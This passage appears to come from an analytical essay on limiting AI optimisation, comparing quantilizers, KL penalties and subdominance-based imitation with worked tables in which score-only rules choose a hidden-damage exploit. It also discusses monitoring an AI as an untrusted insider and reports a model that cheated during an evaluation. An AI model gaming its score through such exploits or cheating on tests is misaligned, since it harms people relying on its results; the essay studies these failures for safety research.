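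### Acceptable or superhuman

The two main papers on subdominance describe nearly the same achievement in very different terms. In 2022, Ziebart and colleagues called an imitator $\gamma$-superhuman if it dominates at least a share $\gamma$ of demonstrations, and argued that the ideal goal of imitation learning, and of AI more broadly, is to dominate all human behaviour. In 2025, Shah and colleagues called a policy $\gamma$-satisficing if it is acceptable to at least a share $\gamma$ of demonstrators, but they also measured acceptability by dominance.

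The definitions differ because a demonstrator may accept behaviour that doesn't dominate the demonstration. But the training procedure can't detect this leniency, so it pushes towards dominance whichever name the researchers use. Calling the system "satisficing" is therefore no evidence that it optimises less.

Memarrast and colleagues point out that if strict dominance is required, at most a share $1-\gamma$ of human decision-makers can be $\gamma$-superhuman. Some member of the $\gamma$-superhuman group must dominate nobody else in it. That person dominates at least a share $\gamma$ of people, all of whom must be outside the group, so the group can contain at most a share $1-\gamma$. An imitator that dominates 90% of demonstrations is therefore doing something that at most 10% of demonstrators can do. The true share may be far smaller, because many pairs of demonstrations involve trade-offs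 and neither dominates the other.

If a designer samples human behaviour but keeps only the attempts that strictly dominate at least 90% of all attempts, the result is a quantilizer with a $q$ of at most 10%. Its hidden cost can therefore be 10 or more times that of ordinary behaviour. With a threshold of 99%, the factor is at least 100. The more demonstrators a system is guaranteed to satisfy through dominance, the less its closeness to human behaviour can protect them from unmeasured costs.

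The conflict is milder when people are easy to please. If every pilot would accept an ordinary landing, copying ordinary landings satisfies everyone and hardly departs from human behaviour. Designers would have to ask the pilots what they would accept, because demonstrations alone don't show it.

### One choice under different rules

To compare the methods, suppose a system can take one of four actions, and its score doesn't count the damage an action does.

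| Action | Probability among people | Score | Hidden damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 50% | 2 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 30% | 5 | 0 |
| Good | 19% | 8 | 0 |
| Exploit | 1% | 10 | 100 |

The best choice is the good action, which is worth 8 every time. The next table gives the results for rules that use only the score. The KL penalties are relative to human behaviour.

| Rule | Chance of the exploit | Average score | Average score minus damage |
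|---|---|---|---|
| Copy people | 1% | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Maximise | 100% | 10 | −90 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 5% | 8.1 | 3.1 |
| Best-of-5 | 4.9% | 7.0 | 2.1 |
| KL penalty of weight 1 | 26% | 8.3 | −18.0 |
| KL penalty of weight 2 | 9% | 7.0 | −1.8 |
| Any action scoring at least 7 | Undetermined | 8 to 10 | −90 to 8 |

The threshold rule permits both the good action and the exploit, and gives no basis for choosing between them. The KL penalties do badly for the same reason as in the trading example. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) treats reinforcement learning from human feedback as the same kind of exponential reweighting, and proves that it can amplify errors in the reward. The quantilizer limits the harm but is no better overall than copying people, because the extra damage cancels the higher score.

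To calculate subdominance, let the cost be 10 minus the score, and suppose there are ten demonstrations: five poor, three ordinary and two good. None contains the exploit. The table gives each action's average subdominance, where lower is better.

| Action | Cost only, slope 1 | Cost and damage, slopes 1 | Cost and damage, best slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 3.1 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Ordinary | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
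| Good | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Exploit | 0 | 101 | 1.0 |

If cost is the only feature, the exploit is the only action that beats the two good demonstrations by the margin, so only the exploit has a loss of zero. A system that minimises subdominance therefore takes the exploit every time, just as the maximiser does, even though the loss is flat beyond the margin.

When damage is a second feature and the slopes are fixed, the exploit loses by a wide margin. This supports the third claim, that doing well on one feature can't make up for harm on another. A weighted sum of the two features would also reject the exploit unless the weight on damage were very small, but the designer would have to choose that weight, whereas subdominance takes its standard from the demonstrations.

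### When learned slopes ignore a harm

In the last column, each action gets the slopes that suit it best, ignoring the small penalty on steep slopes, and the exploit wins again. A slope of zero fixes a feature's contribution at 1, so under the best slopes no feature can contribute more than 1, however much harm the imitator does. The good action also gets 1 for damage, because it only ties with the demonstrations, which caused no damage either. The damage feature therefore no longer separates the two actions, so the exploit wins on cost.

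Shah and colleagues suggest two remedies for slopes of zero. One, starting from a reasonably good policy, doesn't work here. A policy that never uses the exploit ties with every demonstration on damage, so the slope doesn't affect its subdominance, and any penalty on slopes pushes the slope to zero. The other remedy, keeping the slopes above zero, works well. A minimum slope of just over 0.002 on damage is enough to make the good action win, because the exploit's damage is so large.

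The problem depends on what the demonstrators did. If three of the ten demonstrations had caused even slight damage, the good action would beat them on that feature and win by 0.9 to 1.0. Learned slopes are therefore least reliable for harms that no demonstrator caused, and catastrophic harms are usually of this kind. A designer who knows about such a harm should set its slope by hand instead of learning it.

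None of this helps with a harm that the designer didn't think to measure, because subdominance doesn't depend on how rare an action is. Suppose only one person in a million would use the exploit, and the rest of its earlier probability moves to the poor action. The quantilizer's chance of using the exploit falls from 5% to 0.0005%. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the chance falls from 26% to about 0.004%, but the system that minimises subdominance on cost alone still uses the exploit every time.

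In practice, training may never find such a rare action. MinSubFI starts from a policy trained on the demonstrations and changes it gradually. The offline variant never tries new actions, so it can't discover an exploit that the recordings don't contain. But this protection depends on limited exploration, and a stronger learner may explore much more. Shah and colleagues have already seen one exploit of this general type, in the policies that learned to end attempts early.

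Acceptability training can therefore prevent harm on features the designer measures, provided the slopes don't collapse, but it doesn't limit how far the system moves from human behaviour. In the notation above, it changes $g$, and it limits $k$ only if the imitator can beat every demonstration without an exploit.

### Does limiting optimisation cost too much?

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) doubt that limiting optimisation is worth the loss in performance, even when it works. Their paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sets out Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from advanced AI. (The lead author is not the Shah behind MinSubFI.) They expect limited optimisation to reduce performance significantly, because it restricts all of a system's planning and execution, whether harmful or not.

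Their plan relies on more selective measures. Developers would use AI to improve human oversight, train the system using that oversight, and then treat the finished system as an untrusted insider. Monitoring can block a suspicious action without making every other action worse. The plan also assumes that AI will surpass human level, so a method that keeps a system close to human behaviour gives up much of what developers want from the system.

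How much value the quantilizer loses depends on how often people take the best action. Suppose the rare fourth action is a real discovery, worth 100 and harmless. A maximiser always takes it and gets 100, while the 20% quantilizer takes it 5% of the time and averages 12.6. The quantilizer treats discoveries and exploits alike, since both are rare and score well. But if people take the best action fairly often, the loss is small. With the fourth action removed, the quantilizer scores almost as well as the maximiser.

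DeepMind's judgement is therefore most convincing for research and other work whose value comes from doing what people can't. It is less convincing for routine work, particularly if the score is flawed. In the robot tests by Khattar and colleagues, soft selection completed slightly more attempts safely than picking the highest-scoring action, though the difference could be due to chance. Unrestricted optimisation of a score also causes problems, as when METR could not get a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. A limit on optimisation could be useful as a second defence because, unlike the selective measures, it doesn't depend on a monitor that detects the harm.

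Limits that developers can adjust also pose a practical problem. Demski and Garrabrant call the quantilizer's setting a knob that seems to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. In the four-action example, lowering $q$ from 20% to 5% raises the average score from 8.1 to 8.4 and the chance of the exploit from 5% to 20%. Lowering it to 1% raises the average score to 10 and the chance of the exploit to 100%. A developer who sees only the score sees steady improvement, so a limit that reduces performance gives developers a continuing incentive to loosen it.

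MinSubFI largely avoids the performance objection. Its online variant beat the demonstrations' average return on all five tasks, and a policy can improve without limit as long as no feature gets worse. This is possible because MinSubFI doesn't keep the system near human behaviour, which is also why it doesn't protect against unmeasured harm.

### Acceptability tests within a trusted base

The two approaches have different weaknesses, so a designer could combine them. The simplest way is to draw actions from a trusted imitator, reject those that fail an acceptability test, and take the first one that passes. Like the satisficer that draws from a base distribution, this system is a quantilizer, with $q$ equal to the share of the imitator's actions that pass. The test blocks the harms it measures, and drawing from the imitator limits other harms.

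Suppose the test requires a score of at least 7 and no detected damage, and the detector misses one exploit in ten. The good action, which has a base probability of 19%, passes, and so do the undetected exploits, which together have a base probability of 0.1%. The system then uses an exploit about 0.5% of the time, and its average score minus damage is about 7.5, much better than any score-only rule in the earlier table that has a determinate result. With the same faulty detector, minimising subdominance would choose an undetected exploit every time, even with fixed slopes, because the exploit's loss is 1.0 and the good action's is 1.2.

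A second possibility is to train on subdominance with a KL penalty, and here the flat loss does help. The exploit scores 2 points more than the good action, but on cost alone its subdominance is only 0.2 lower. With subdominance as the reward and a penalty weight of 1, the exploit's probability is about 3.5%. Training on the raw score needs a penalty weight of about 2.5 to give the same average score, 6.6, and the exploit's probability is then about 6.4%. Subdominance roughly halves the risk in this example without measuring damage, because there is less to gain from going far beyond the demonstrations. The result depends on the numbers chosen, especially the slope. With a slope of 10, the good action's subdominance on cost would still be 0.2, but the penalties for the poor and ordinary actions would be much larger.

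Filtering has the advantage of keeping the test separate from the imitator. Gans argues more generally for training systems to predict accurately and applying preferences afterwards, because building one set of preferences into training can destroy information that other users need. His main result covers yes-or-no predictions under certain conditions, and it can reverse when people find it too hard to apply the preferences themselves. But the reasoning fits demonstrators whose standards change. If a pilot becomes stricter with experience, a designer can change the test without retraining the imitator.

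The combination still has the weaknesses of quantilizers, including the errors of a learned imitator and risk that multiplies over many steps. Testing whole trajectories avoids the second problem, but requires a simulator or a good model of the environment. A strict test also takes many draws to pass. If it requires dominating 99% of demonstrations, at most 1% of human attempts can pass, so the system needs at least 100 draws on average. The designer could cap the number of draws and have the system ask a person for help when nothing passes, as the pessimistic imitator does.

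Researchers could first train MinSubFI on the lunar lander without one of its cost features, such as rotation, and measure that feature throughout training. If rotation gets steadily worse while subdominance falls, the method is over-optimising an incomplete standard. They could then repeat the run with a KL penalty or with filtering, and compare the versions at the same average return. They could also ask the players which landings they would accept, to see how much of the extra optimisation anyone wanted.
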